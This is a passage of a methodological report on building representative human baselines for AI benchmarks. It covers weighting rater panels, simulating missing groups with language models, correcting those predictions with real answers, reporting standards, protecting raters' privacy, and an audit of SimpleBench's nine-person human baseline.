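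Zou argues that the last row is wrong because everyone in the sample uses AI. An 80-year-old participant can represent 80-year-olds who use AI, but giving that person more weight doesn't add the views of those who don't use it. The argument is sound, though it doesn't prove that the other rows are right. Zou calls the sample representative of AI users, but the weights can only make it so for the attributes they include. For example, people on Prolific may well try more assistants than other AI users of the same age and education.

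### When each item has only a few raters

Weighting a whole panel doesn't make the raters of each item representative. In *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024) had 2,030 people rate the accuracy of 5,513 tweets about Covid-19, with an average of 7.7 ratings per tweet. With eight raters per tweet, a group that makes up a tenth of the panel would be missing from about 43% of tweets, and those tweets would have no ratings from that group to weight.

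Raking the panel to census and election figures hardly changed the tweets' scores, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the unweighted averages. The researchers also used a multilevel model to predict how each kind of person would rate each tweet, then averaged the predictions, weighting each by that group's share of the population. If no Republican had rated a tweet, the model could use other people's ratings of it and Republicans' ratings of other tweets on the same topic. These scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the unweighted averages.

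That lower correlation shows the model changed the scores more, but not that it improved them. Its predictions depend on the assumption that Republicans react in much the same way to different tweets about the White House. This assumption may be good enough for an average over thousands of tweets, but it is a weak basis for deciding that one tweet is false.

### Copying labels from missing groups

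Some software for training models can't easily use weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, proposed copying labels from under-represented raters instead. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), scales post-stratification weights and rounds them to whole numbers to set how many times each label appears.

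They tested it in a simulation, starting with 3,000 real tweets and 12 labels for each. They imagined a population in which half of the people are less likely to call a tweet offensive and half are more likely to. If 40% of the original raters called a tweet offensive, for instance, the less sensitive people might do so 30% of the time and the more sensitive ones 50%. This shift of 10 points either way is one of six that they tried, from 5 to 30 points. They then compared four sets of labels:

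| Set of labels | Less sensitive raters per tweet | More sensitive raters per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

In the 9-label set, the less sensitive raters make up two-thirds of the panel but half the population, so their weight is 0.50 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75. The other raters' weight is 0.50 ÷ 0.33 = 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR keeps the first group's labels as they are and duplicates each label from the second group.

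Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each set. They then measured its calibration, or how closely its predicted probabilities matched the share of people who called each tweet offensive. With the unbalanced labels, the errors grew as the two groups disagreed more. This happened even with 12 labels per tweet, so a shortage of labels wasn't the cause. With PAIR, calibration was about as good as with the representative labels.

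The F1 score barely differed between the four sets. It measures how well a model's yes-or-no answers find the offensive tweets without too many false alarms. If a mismatch lowers the share of "offensive" labels on a tweet from 90% to 80%, the predicted probability is wrong, but the answer is still yes.

PAIR brought no clear improvement for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the label's rarity and to the design of their simulation. The measure of calibration probably contributed too. If none of the original raters called a tweet hateful and the simulated shift is 20 points, the less sensitive half of the population stays at 0%, because the rate can't go lower, while the other half rises to 20%. The population's true rate is then 10%, but the calibration measure used the original 0% as the right answer, which favoured panels with too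 few sensitive raters.

The problem disappears for ambiguous tweets, which 40% to 60% of the original raters had labelled as hateful. The models trained with PAIR or representative labels seemed to do better than the other two on both measures for these tweets. The simulation used only one random draw of each set of labels, so small differences could be due to chance.

#### From training to evaluation

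The same arithmetic works for the labels a benchmark scores models against. Weighting can change the scores noticeably if the benchmark compares a model's predictions with the share of people who chose each label. If it uses only the majority label, weighting matters mainly for items on which people are closely divided.

Evaluators usually don't need to copy answers, since weights give the same average without rounding. Copying can also produce a margin of error that is too small, because the copies add no new information. To apply the weights of 0.57 and 2.0 to the panel of 1,000, a researcher could include each younger rater's answer twice and each older rater's seven times, for a total of 3,500 rows. A program that treats these as 3,500 people would report a margin of error of ± 1.7 points, when the correct margin is ± 3.6.

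Researchers can estimate a realistic margin of error with the bootstrap. They draw 1,000 people at random from the original panel, allowing repeats, and recalculate the weights and the result. Doing this a thousand times shows how much the result varies with the choice of raters.

### When weighting fails

PAIR worked in the simulation partly because Eckman and colleagues knew exactly which attribute mattered and because simulated raters of the same type behaved alike. In a real pool, older people who sign up may judge differently from older users. Suppose older raters in the company's pool prefer A 50% of the time, while the company's older users prefer it 40% of the time.

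| | Younger people prefer A | Older people prefer A | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, unweighted | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| Panel, weighted to users' ages | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Users | 60% | 40% | 48% |

Weighting removes only 3 of the 9 points of error, and the company still picks the wrong model. The weights correct the age mix, but they also double the influence of the older raters, who differ from older users by 10 points. That difference adds 3 points of error when older raters count for 30% of the panel and 6 points when they are weighted to 60%.

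Weighting can even make a result less accurate. If the older people in the pool preferred A 70% of the time, weighting would raise the panel's figure from 63% to 66%, further from the correct 48%.

#### A test on 24 known answers

Mercer and colleagues measured how much error weighting removes. They compared results from more than 30,000 interviews, conducted in 2016 through three online panels of volunteers, against 24 figures from high-quality government and academic surveys. Before weighting, the answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Weighting by age, sex, education, race and region reduced the average error only to 7.6 points, and the best method they tried, which also used political attributes, reduced it to 6.0.

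The choice of attributes mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding political attributes, such as party and voter registration, removed another 1.4 points of error on average, while complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The political attributes helped most with questions about voting and other political activity, where they and the demographics together cut the average error from 22.3 to 10.6 points. They slightly increased the error on questions about personal finances.

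Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews shrank the average margin of error from ± 1.8 to ± 0.5 points, but the bias after raking stayed at 6.3.

These figures may understate how much demographic weighting helps with a typical rater panel. The companies that supplied the interviews had already filled demographic quotas, which left less for weighting to correct. Half of the questions also had errors below 4 points before weighting. The largest errors were on questions about voting and volunteering, which people who volunteer for surveys are especially likely to do. Preferences between chatbots may be less closely linked to joining a panel, but this would need to be checked.

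#### Empty strata

Weighting can't correct for a stratum with nobody in the panel, because the stratum's weight would be its target share divided by zero. Besides the remedies for unfilled quotas, the researcher can use a multilevel model to predict the stratum's answers from other groups. Like merging strata, this assumes that the missing people judge similarly to people in those groups.

### Checking a weighted result

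Researchers can easily check a weighted result by changing the weighting attributes and seeing whether the result moves. In Zou's survey, adding industry to age and education changed ChatGPT's share by only 0.2 points, while adding estimated income and employment changed it by 2.7. Zou didn't use the income and employment weights for the main results because they relied on an untested assumption about how AI use varies with those attributes. If the winner changes whenever someone adds a plausible attribute, the company should treat the models as tied. A stable result is reassuring about the attributes researchers tried, but every version comes from the same pool and can share the same hidden bias.

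Researchers can check for that bias by asking raters questions whose answers are already known for the target population, as Mercer and colleagues did with their 24 questions. For example, a company's records might show that 30% of its users open the product every day. If 60% of the weighted panel say they do, the panel still has too many enthusiasts, and the company can also weight by frequency of use.

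A small random sample of users is a stronger check. If the company picked 200 users at random and all of them answered, their result would have a typical error of 3.5 points. The weighted panel of 1,000 in the failed example has a typical error of about 6.3 points, nearly all of it bias, so the company would do better to rely on the 200. The sample would be less useful for proving that the panel is biased, because a true difference of 6 points would be only about 1.5 standard errors. In practice, some of the 200 would decline to answer, which could bring back self-selection.

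A random sample can supply attributes that the census lacks, such as attitudes to technology, even if nobody has asked its members to compare the models. Arletti and colleagues describe a doubly robust method for using such a sample, which combines two statistical models. One estimates how likely different kinds of people are to be in the panel, and the other predicts their answers. With enough data, the combined estimate is correct if either model is. Both can fail if people join the panel because of the preference that the study is measuring.

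The company can also calculate how much users would have to differ from people of the same age in the pool to reverse its conclusion. A's weighted result is 54%, so A would lose its majority if the true figure were more than 4 points lower. Older people make up 60% of users, so this would happen if the share preferring A were about 7 points lower among older users than among older people in the pool (4 ÷ 0.60 = 6.7). If younger users differed in the same direction, a gap of 4 points in each group would be enough. Gaps of that size are quite plausible, so 54% is weak evidence that users prefer A. A result of 70% would be much stronger evidence, since the gap in both groups would have to be 20 points.

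The same approach works for an empty stratum. If 5% of users are missing from the panel and A gets 54% among the rest, the overall figure must lie between 51.3% (if none of the missing users prefer A) and 56.3% (if all of them do), so A wins either way. If 10% are missing, the range is 48.6% to 58.6%, and the company can't name a winner without knowing or assuming something about the missing users.

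## Using language models in place of missing people

A company that can't recruit some of its users has to assume how they would answer, and it can use a language model to do this in two ways. In persona prompting, researchers describe a person to the model, such as a retired 70-year-old woman with a high-school diploma, and ask it to answer as she would. They can also train a model on real raters' labels and attributes to predict how other people would judge. Both methods are inexpensive, but they are least reliable for groups with few or no real answers to learn from.

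### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Mohammadi and colleagues, who studied judgments of sexist tweets, also tested personas. Their prompts gave a person's gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, using 56 combinations found among the real raters. Four models labelled 692 tweets. Each model answered six times per tweet, to imitate six raters, and its majority answer became its label for the tweet.

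| Model | English, no persona | English, persona | Spanish, no persona | Spanish, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 47% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 78% | 81% | 80% |

Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons and rose in one. Most of the changes are small, since one or two percentage points here is three to seven tweets. The test is also a poor measure of how groups differ, because a majority vote hides minority views. A persona could have captured how older women differ from other raters without improving these scores.

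In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate the offensiveness and politeness of texts from POPQUORN. They first gave the models no persona and compared their ratings with those of real raters in different demographic groups. On the five-point offensiveness scale, the models were about 0.2 points further from Black raters than from White ones. The distance also grew by about 0.01 points per year of a rater's age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. A model without a persona would therefore be a particularly poor substitute for older people, who are often missing from online panels.

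Schäfer and colleagues then added personas to the prompt, which moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness. They also tried placebo personas, with a height, a star sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something the person enjoys. The placebos sometimes moved the ratings more than the real attributes did, although no particular house number or star sign had a consistent effect. A model's answer can therefore change simply because the prompt has changed. Schäfer and colleagues did not test whether the real personas brought the ratings closer to those of people with the same attributes, which is what matters if the model is to replace them.

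Some evidence also suggests that models have no fixed default group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with raters in four datasets. The estimated chance that a model agreed with a rater was between 46% and 55% for every group. The models agreed slightly more with White raters in POPQUORN but slightly more with non-White raters in a toxicity dataset. Disagreement among the human raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did.

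The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues combined all non-White raters into one group, which would dilute a difference specific to Black raters. Their regressions also didn't account for which rater gave each rating, so some of the small differences they found may be due to chance.

### Training a model on real raters

Training a model on human labels gives it evidence of how people judge, but it may learn about individual raters rather than their demographic groups. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

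When the same raters appeared in training and testing, their attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks. Their ID numbers improved the predictions much more, and adding attributes to the ID numbers made almost no difference. When the test raters were new, neither attributes nor ID numbers meaningfully improved the predictions over using the text alone.

Demographic attributes helped most for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as precisely as an ID number, and the model can learn her personal rating habits. There was no consistent gain for combinations that many raters shared. A developer who tests such a model on raters from its training data could easily conclude that it can predict how a group rates when it has only memorised a few members.

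*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluation framework that avoids this mistake. It treats the annotators, who supply the training labels, and the users, whose judgments the model has to predict, as different people. The model may be given a user's attributes, a few of the user's own labels, or both. In the strictest version, neither the users nor the test texts appear in the training data.

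The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Lo and colleagues prompted without further training.

| Dataset | Text only | User's attributes | Five of the user's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (irony) | 52.9 | 48.4 | 54.6 |
| BREXIT (abusive language) | 50.2 | 52.7 | 33.0 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 59.3 | 51.5 | 62.6 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 29.0 | 29.8 | 35.5 |

Five real labels were more useful than attributes on every dataset except BREXIT, which had only six raters. The effect of attributes depends on the model. They improved Mixtral's scores on three of the four datasets. With RoBERTa, which Lo and colleagues trained on the annotators' labels, attributes raised the DICES score from 34.0 to 40.0 for new users and new texts but changed the other three scores by less than 1.5 points.

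### Better averages, but large errors

These tests mostly score predictions about individuals, whereas a baseline usually needs an average. Wang and colleagues, who argued that averaging reveals group differences, scored both individual and average predictions. They prompted nine models and trained four, using the DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN datasets. The models predicted whether each rater would call a text offensive, either from the text alone or after reasoning about how the rater's attributes might affect the judgment. In the table, 50% balanced accuracy is no better than guessing. The other rows give the mean squared error in the predicted share of people who call a text offensive.

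| Prediction | Prompted, text only | Prompted, with attributes | Trained, text only | Trained, with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (balanced accuracy) | 58.7% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Group averages (error) | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Population averages (error) | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

Giving the models raters' attributes did not improve individual predictions, but it cut the error in population averages by about a third for both kinds of model. The prompted models' gains can't come from recognising familiar raters, because Wang and colleagues had not trained them on anyone's labels.

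The remaining errors are still large. The square root of 0.075 is 0.27, so even the best figure in the table means that a typical prediction is 27 percentage points off. If 40% of people find a text offensive, the model might easily predict 13% or 67%. (A little of this error comes from the small number of real raters per text.)

Asking a model directly what share of people would object worked better than simulating people one by one. When asked directly, the trained models had a typical error of about 21 points without attributes and 19 with them. BERT, a small language model from 2018, had a lower error of about 17 points after training on individual labels, and adding attributes to it made practically no difference.

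Part of the improvement also has little to do with capturing how groups differ. Without rater attributes, the models predicted for 37.1% of the texts that fewer than 10% of people would object, when this was true of only 16.8%. Mentioning a rater's background reduced the 37.1% to about 26%, probably by prompting the models to account for disagreement among people. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the models could identify which texts a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently, the best result was less than 4 percentage points above chance.

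The most relevant experiment left some groups out of training, including Brazilians and people aged 50 and over. The group-average error was 0.255 for groups included in training and 0.310 for groups left out. For population averages, the error rose from 0.070 to 0.122, or from about 26 to 35 percentage points after taking square roots. The experiment tested one model on one dataset, and the left-out groups may have had fewer raters per text, which would make the comparison noisier. Still, it suggests that predictions are worse for groups missing from the training data, which are the groups a company would most want to use predictions for.

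### CrowdLLM and its two workers

*CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines a general language model with a small network trained on real people's answers. The language model gives one reference answer to each question. The network then adjusts that answer for each simulated worker, based on a profile that includes age, gender and education. This is meant to make the answers more varied, because members of simulated crowds often answer too much alike.

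On POPQUORN's offensiveness task, CrowdLLM's average rating was off by 0.45 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.65 for persona prompting and 0.86 for a plain prompt. Its advantage was smaller for rating question difficulty, where it was off by 0.65, compared with 0.73 for persona prompting and 0.71 for a plain prompt. CrowdLLM also predicted Amazon ratings of beauty products and musical instruments much better than prompting.

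CrowdLLM reportedly worked about as well when trained on 1% of the workers, who gave about 100 responses in total, as when trained on all of them. On the offensiveness task, where each worker rated about 50 comments, 1% is about two people. Two people can't represent the variety of views in a population, but their ratings may have taught the network something simpler, such as how rarely people use the top of the scale. The test workers also came from the same pool as the training workers, so the result doesn't show that CrowdLLM can represent a group missing from the pool.

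A third test used 180 people in Zurich who each chose five of 24 city projects. Persona prompting was off by an average of 10 votes per project, compared with 5 for random choices and 4 for CrowdLLM. If these counts refer to the 36 voters Lin and colleagues set aside for testing, the average project received only 7.5 votes. CrowdLLM's error would then be more than half the average, which is too large for it to replace a real vote.

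### A competition on unreleased surveys

Public datasets are a weak test of how well a model simulates survey respondents because the model may have seen their answers in training. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) describes a competition that uses unreleased surveys from the UN refugee agency, UNICEF and the World Bank. The surveys cover about 40,000 people in 14 countries, including Syrian refugees, adults asked about religion and vaccination, and job seekers in southern Africa and Nigeria.

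Entrants never see the real answers. They submit code, which the organisers run without an internet connection, and get back a single score and the running time. The code receives some of each person's answers and has to give probabilities for the rest. In the refugee survey, for example, it always receives 17 items and has to predict 213.

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions were no better than using the whole group's answer proportions for every respondent. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If half of the respondents say yes to a question, and a model puts 80% on one answer each time but is right only half the time, it scores below 0 because predicting 50% for everyone would have been more accurate.

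In early November 2026, shortly before the deadline for development submissions, the competition's website listed no results. A high score would be much better evidence than a test on raters from a familiar pool, but it would not show that a model can predict how refugees would rate a chatbot's answers, because the surveys ask about other things.

### Why a simulated standard is circular

A human baseline is supposed to be a standard independent of the models being tested. If a model supplies the human answers, part of the comparison is between one model and another. Suppose a company simulates its older users with a model and then compares two chatbots, one of which is built on that same model. The simulated users may well favour answers that resemble the model's own. A chatbot that had learned what older people want would lose points wherever their preferences differ from those of the simulated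 users.

A simulated participant's score in a performance baseline is only a prediction of how people would score, and any error in that prediction distorts every model's measured lead over people. Crowdworkers who secretly answer with AI cause a similar problem, but here the researchers choose to use AI.

Simulating more people enlarges the sample but doesn't reduce its bias. SimulacraBench similarly warns that surveys consisting only of predictions inherit the model's bias, and that "nothing in the design reveals it".

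### Correcting predictions with real answers

A small sample of real people from the missing group can reveal the bias and correct it. This approach is called prediction-powered inference, and Lin and colleagues adapt a version of it from Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). Suppose a company wants to know what share of a chatbot's 1,000 replies older users would call rude:

1. The model predicts older users' judgments of all 1,000 replies. The average prediction is 30% rude.
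2. Real older users judge 100 of the replies, chosen at random, and call 20% of them rude.
3. For those same 100 replies, the model had predicted 32%, so it was 12 points too high.
4. The company subtracts this error from the average for all the replies, which gives 30% − 12% = 18%.

The result is 18% rather than the 20% that people reported because the model's predictions suggest that the 100 replies were slightly ruder than the rest. People's answers set the overall level, and the model's predictions only adjust it for chance differences between the 100 replies and the rest. Adding 20 points to every prediction would therefore still give 18%.

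A model that predicts badly can make the result less precise, so it is better to control how much influence it has:

estimate = people's average + λ × (model's average for all replies − model's average for the judged replies)

With λ = 1, this gives 20% + (30% − 32%) = 18%, as before. With λ = 0, it ignores the model and gives 20%. The best λ depends on how well the predictions follow the real answers. If the model has covered far more replies than people have, the real answers are then worth this many:

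worth = number of real answers ÷ (1 − correlation²)

The first three correlations below are rough values based on Wang and colleagues' results. For the averages, each "answer" is one text that several people judged.

| What the model predicts | Correlation | 100 real answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One person's label | 0.17 | 103 |
| A group's average for a text | 0.30 | 110 |
| The population's average for a text | 0.60 | 156 |
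| Hypothetical excellent predictions | 0.90 | 526 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to a missing group, and in them the model's predictions add almost nothing. With yes-or-no predictions, a correlation of 0.17 and λ = 1, the estimate from 100 real answers would be only as precise as one from about 60 real answers alone, so the company would do better to ignore the model. Today's best models might predict more accurately than those Wang and colleagues tested, and the company can check this by calculating the correlation in its own sample.

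Like weighting, the correction works only if the people who respond resemble the rest of their group. The company should also use answers that weren't used to train the model or choose the prompt, because a model usually fits answers used for either purpose better than new ones. Lin and colleagues' margin of error for CrowdLLM relies on the model's errors on its training data, so it could be too narrow.

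Surveying a small random sample of the missing people is often enough, without using a language model. In the previous section's example, 54% of the users the panel covered preferred A, but with 10% of users missing, A's overall share could be from 48.6% to 58.6%. Suppose the company picks 100 of the missing users at random, all of them answer, and 38% prefer A. The overall figure is then 0.90 × 54% + 0.10 × 38% = 52.4%. The margin of error for the missing group is almost 10 points, but because the group is a tenth of all users, it adds only about one point of uncertainty to the total.

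## Reporting a baseline and judging a published one

A company that has recruited by group, weighted the results and surveyed some of the people it missed still has to publish enough detail for readers to adapt its figures, since their target population may be different. If it reports only that its users prefer model B by 52% to 48%, a reader whose own users are mostly young can't tell which model they would prefer. If it also reports that younger raters preferred A 60% of the time and older raters 40%, a reader whose users are 80% younger and 20% older can calculate that A would win with 56% of preferences (0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 40%).

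### What to report

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Target population, with place, period and unit | Without it, no one can say whether there is a mismatch |
| Recruitment route and dates | Readers can look up what others know about the pool |
| Eligibility rules and screening tests | A filter such as "native speaker with a degree" changes whom the result describes |
| Exclusions and dropouts, by reason and group | Removing people who struggled or disagreed can change the score |
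| Numbers of people, items and answers | 13,000 labels from 262 people are worth far less than 13,000 from different people |
| Attributes of the final sample beside the target's shares | Readers can calculate the mismatch |
| Pay, time limits, instructions and permitted tools | These affect who takes part, how hard they try and how comparable the model's test is |
| Results by group, with intervals | Readers can reweight the result for their own users |
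| Weights, their source and the effective sample size | Readers can check whether a few people dominate the result |
| Individual answers and attributes, where privacy allows | Others can test for problems that the researchers missed |

Researchers should count exclusions separately for each group. If a panel starts with equal numbers of younger and older people and an attention check removes 5% of the younger ones and 20% of the older ones, younger people make up 54% of the final panel. The older people who remain may also be more careful than most people their age.

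Researchers with individual-level data can revise a conclusion years later. Maurer and colleagues could add a rater term to the POPQUORN analysis only because the dataset recorded who gave each rating.

A baseline report should also disclose gaps in recruitment and participant data. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of research on how people interact with robots, recommends that researchers report failed attempts to recruit a group, and say which attributes they chose not to collect and why. Otherwise readers may assume that recruitment went to plan.

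### What existing standards ask for

*REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, contains 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. It begins with the population that the claim is about, for example "US children aged between 12 and 18". Later questions cover the source of the sample, why that source represents the population, who was excluded, and where the authors don't expect their findings to hold. The guidance also calls for the number of rows and the number of distinct people. Authors may leave an item blank if they justify it, so a completed checklist can still describe a poor sample.

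The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers representativeness in measure 2.2 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is currently revising. According to NIST's *Measure*, evaluations with human subjects should meet the applicable rules for protecting them and be "representative of the relevant population". NIST suggests that organisations analyse differences between intended and actual users, break results down by group, and set thresholds for how representative a dataset must be, but it doesn't suggest a number. A company could use the mismatch measure and investigate whenever a panel is, say, more than 10 points from its users, although a sensible limit depends on how much the groups disagree.

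*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more specific about human baselines. Its checklist covers the sample, recruitment, how people were encouraged to perform well, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. If people grade the model's answers, the report should describe the graders and how much they agreed.

Two older proposals concern datasets. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the people who wrote and annotated a collection of texts. CrowdWorksheets, from 2022, is a set of questions about crowdsourced annotation, including how the researchers chose their annotators and which perspectives they wanted to include. Both are useful for a judgment baseline, where the raters' verdicts become the standard, but neither includes a method for calculating the effect of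 a mismatch.

### How often researchers report these details

Researchers usually report how many people took part, but often leave out who they were. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) found that 90.1% of papers gave the number of participants and 34.7% gave demographics. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023) reviewed work on generating humour, irony and sarcasm, and found that of 17 papers with a human evaluation, 7 gave any demographic information and 5 reported what participants were paid. Missing demographics matter more here than they would for a task like counting words, because whether someone gets a joke can easily depend on their background.

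*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how computational linguistics papers evaluate long texts written by models, and found that 71% gave some demographic information about their annotators. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that only 7.3% of recent annotation tasks came with the annotators' ages. The two audits covered different papers, but the definition of demographics probably explains much of the gap. Of the papers in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that gave some demographics, half had recruited people they described as domain experts, and 31% had recruited students. A description such as "three students" gives some information about the annotators, but not enough to calculate a mismatch with the intended users.

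The most common number of annotators was three. None of the papers used a power analysis to choose the sample size, and 65% didn't name a recruitment platform, though in some of these cases the researchers may have recruited people directly.

Authors can easily leave out the target population because they tend to think it is obvious. *REFORMS*, the paper behind the checklist, cites a review by Lundberg and colleagues of 32 quantitative papers in a leading sociology journal. A reader could confidently identify the target population in only nine of them. Thinking about populations is part of a sociologist's job, so benchmark builders are unlikely to do better without a reminder.

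Developers' reports on their own models also vary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found noticeable gaps. It suggested that developers could improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another's best practices.

### Publishing attributes without exposing raters

Detailed demographic data can identify participants. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had 61 evaluators of ten nationalities, with only one person each from Romania, Zimbabwe, Korea, Kenya and Nigeria. A table of these counts reveals little by itself, but if the researchers also published each person's attributes and answers, anyone who knew that a Zimbabwean acquaintance had taken part could find that person's age, education and all their moral judgments.

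Removing names doesn't solve this, because a few attributes together can identify one person. The paper's ten nationalities, ten age bands and three levels of education make 300 possible combinations for 61 people, so many of them would be the only person with their combination.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives special protection to information about people's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. These are some of the attributes most likely to affect judgments of offensive text, so researchers can't always avoid collecting them. They should collect only those they plan to test, and tell raters beforehand what they will publish.

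#### Coarse categories and minimum sizes

The simplest protection is to merge small groups. The five single nationalities could become "other countries", with five people. The paper's ten age bands, which include one with only two people, could become three:

| Age | Evaluators |
|---|---|
| 18–34 | 27 |
| 35–54 | 24 |
| 55 and over | 10 |

Readers could still compare these bands with most population figures. Bands that are too wide make the comparison impossible. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) puts 53 of its 115 evaluators in a single band for ages 45 and over, so readers can't tell whether most of them were about 50 or about 75. The paper calls its evaluators a "highly balanced mix" of experts and general users, but only seven were aged 35 to 44. The best bands match the published figures for the target population and are merged only where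 numbers are small.

Setting a minimum size for published groups, such as ten people, loses little useful information, because the margin of error around a preference in a group of ten is already about 31 points. Researchers also have to check that readers can't work out a hidden figure by subtracting the published ones from the total. A minimum size doesn't protect people if everyone in a group gave the same sensitive answer, because publishing the result then reveals each person's answer.

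Merging small groups into "other" can hide the views of minorities. Researchers can at least report that members of a group took part but were too few for separate results. For very small samples, *A Systematic Literature Review of Empiricism and Norms of Reporting* (2021) recommends leaving out demographics that would identify people and stating clearly that they were omitted. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) cautions that a uniform reporting format could endanger at-risk groups, so a panel of political refugees, for example, may need different rules from a panel of office workers.

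#### Controlled access

Researchers can publish group results and share individual answers only with people who apply and agree not to identify anyone. They can also run other people's code on the data and return only the results, as SimulacraBench's organisers do with their surveys. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a synthetic dataset of invented people who resemble the real ones. Others can test their code on it, but it may not preserve the small differences between groups that matter when raters don't match the intended users.

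When details are too dangerous to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for raters' attributes, because an auditor could confirm the age mix and rerun the weighting without releasing anyone's answers.

NIST's guidance on generative AI, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2*, includes anonymisation and differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that no one can tell whether a given person took part. The noise is tolerable in a panel of thousands but would obscure the results of a small one. The guidance also calls for letting people withdraw their consent, which is another reason to control access, since no one can recall a file once others have downloaded it.

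### An audit of SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions. Its home page gives a human baseline of 83.7%, from "our small sample of nine participants". The page also stated that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the SimpleBench team has since crossed that claim out. The audit tests whether the claim was justified when 81.9% was the best model score.

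#### The nine people

The home page describes the target only as people with "unspecialized (high school) knowledge", with no country or age range, and refers readers to a technical report for the method. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's summary marked as unverified, adds that the nine participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, that each answered 25 random questions, and that no one controlled for their IQ. Neither page gives their ages, their pay or how the team found them, so readers cannot calculate the mismatch with any population.

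The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Nine people answering 25 questions each would give 225 answers. A total of 188 correct answers would be 83.6%, and 189 would be 84.0%, so a full set of 225 answers can't produce 83.7%. Some answers may be missing, or the team may have calculated the average differently.

Tabbit also states that the nine participants covered all the questions, whereas Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a page by a research group that tracks benchmarks, says they answered some of them. If each person's 25 questions were drawn independently at random from the 213, the panel would have seen only about 144, and the models would have been scored on about 69 that no participant tried.

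#### The uncertainty

The calculation requires an assumption about how much the nine scores varied. Because each person answered only 25 questions, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about √(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 25), or 7.4 points, even if all nine people were equally able, so 7.4 is a rough minimum. If their abilities also varied with a standard deviation of 7 points, the total would be √(7.4² + 7²), or about 10 points.

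Dividing by the square root of nine gives a standard error of 3.3 points. With so few people, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31 instead of the usual 1.96, so the margin is ±7.7 points.

| Standard deviation of the nine scores | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 points (equal ability) | ± 5.7 points | 78.0% to 89.4% |
| 10 points | ± 7.7 points | 76.0% to 91.4% |
| 15 points | ± 11.5 points | 72.2% to 95.2% |

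All three intervals include 81.9%. An interval would exclude it only if the nine scores had a standard deviation below 2.3 points, which is very unlikely when chance alone produces 7.4. With a standard deviation of 10, a population averaging 81.9% would produce a panel scoring 83.7% or higher about three times in ten. This evidence therefore doesn't show that a model at 81.9% is below human level. Narrowing the margin of error to 1.8 points, the gap between the two scores, would take about 120 people.

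The opposite claim is equally weak, because the 86.6% that Tabbit lists for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 is above the human average but inside all three intervals. SimpleBench's leaderboard of November 2025 had Gemini 3 Pro Preview first at 76.4%, just inside the middle interval, and the next model at 62.4%, well below all three intervals. Models could therefore have reached the average of people like these nine at any time from November 2025 onwards.

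#### What the interval leaves out

These intervals account for chance but not for bias. If the nine people were keener on puzzles than most people with a high-school education, the true average for that population could be well below 83.7%.

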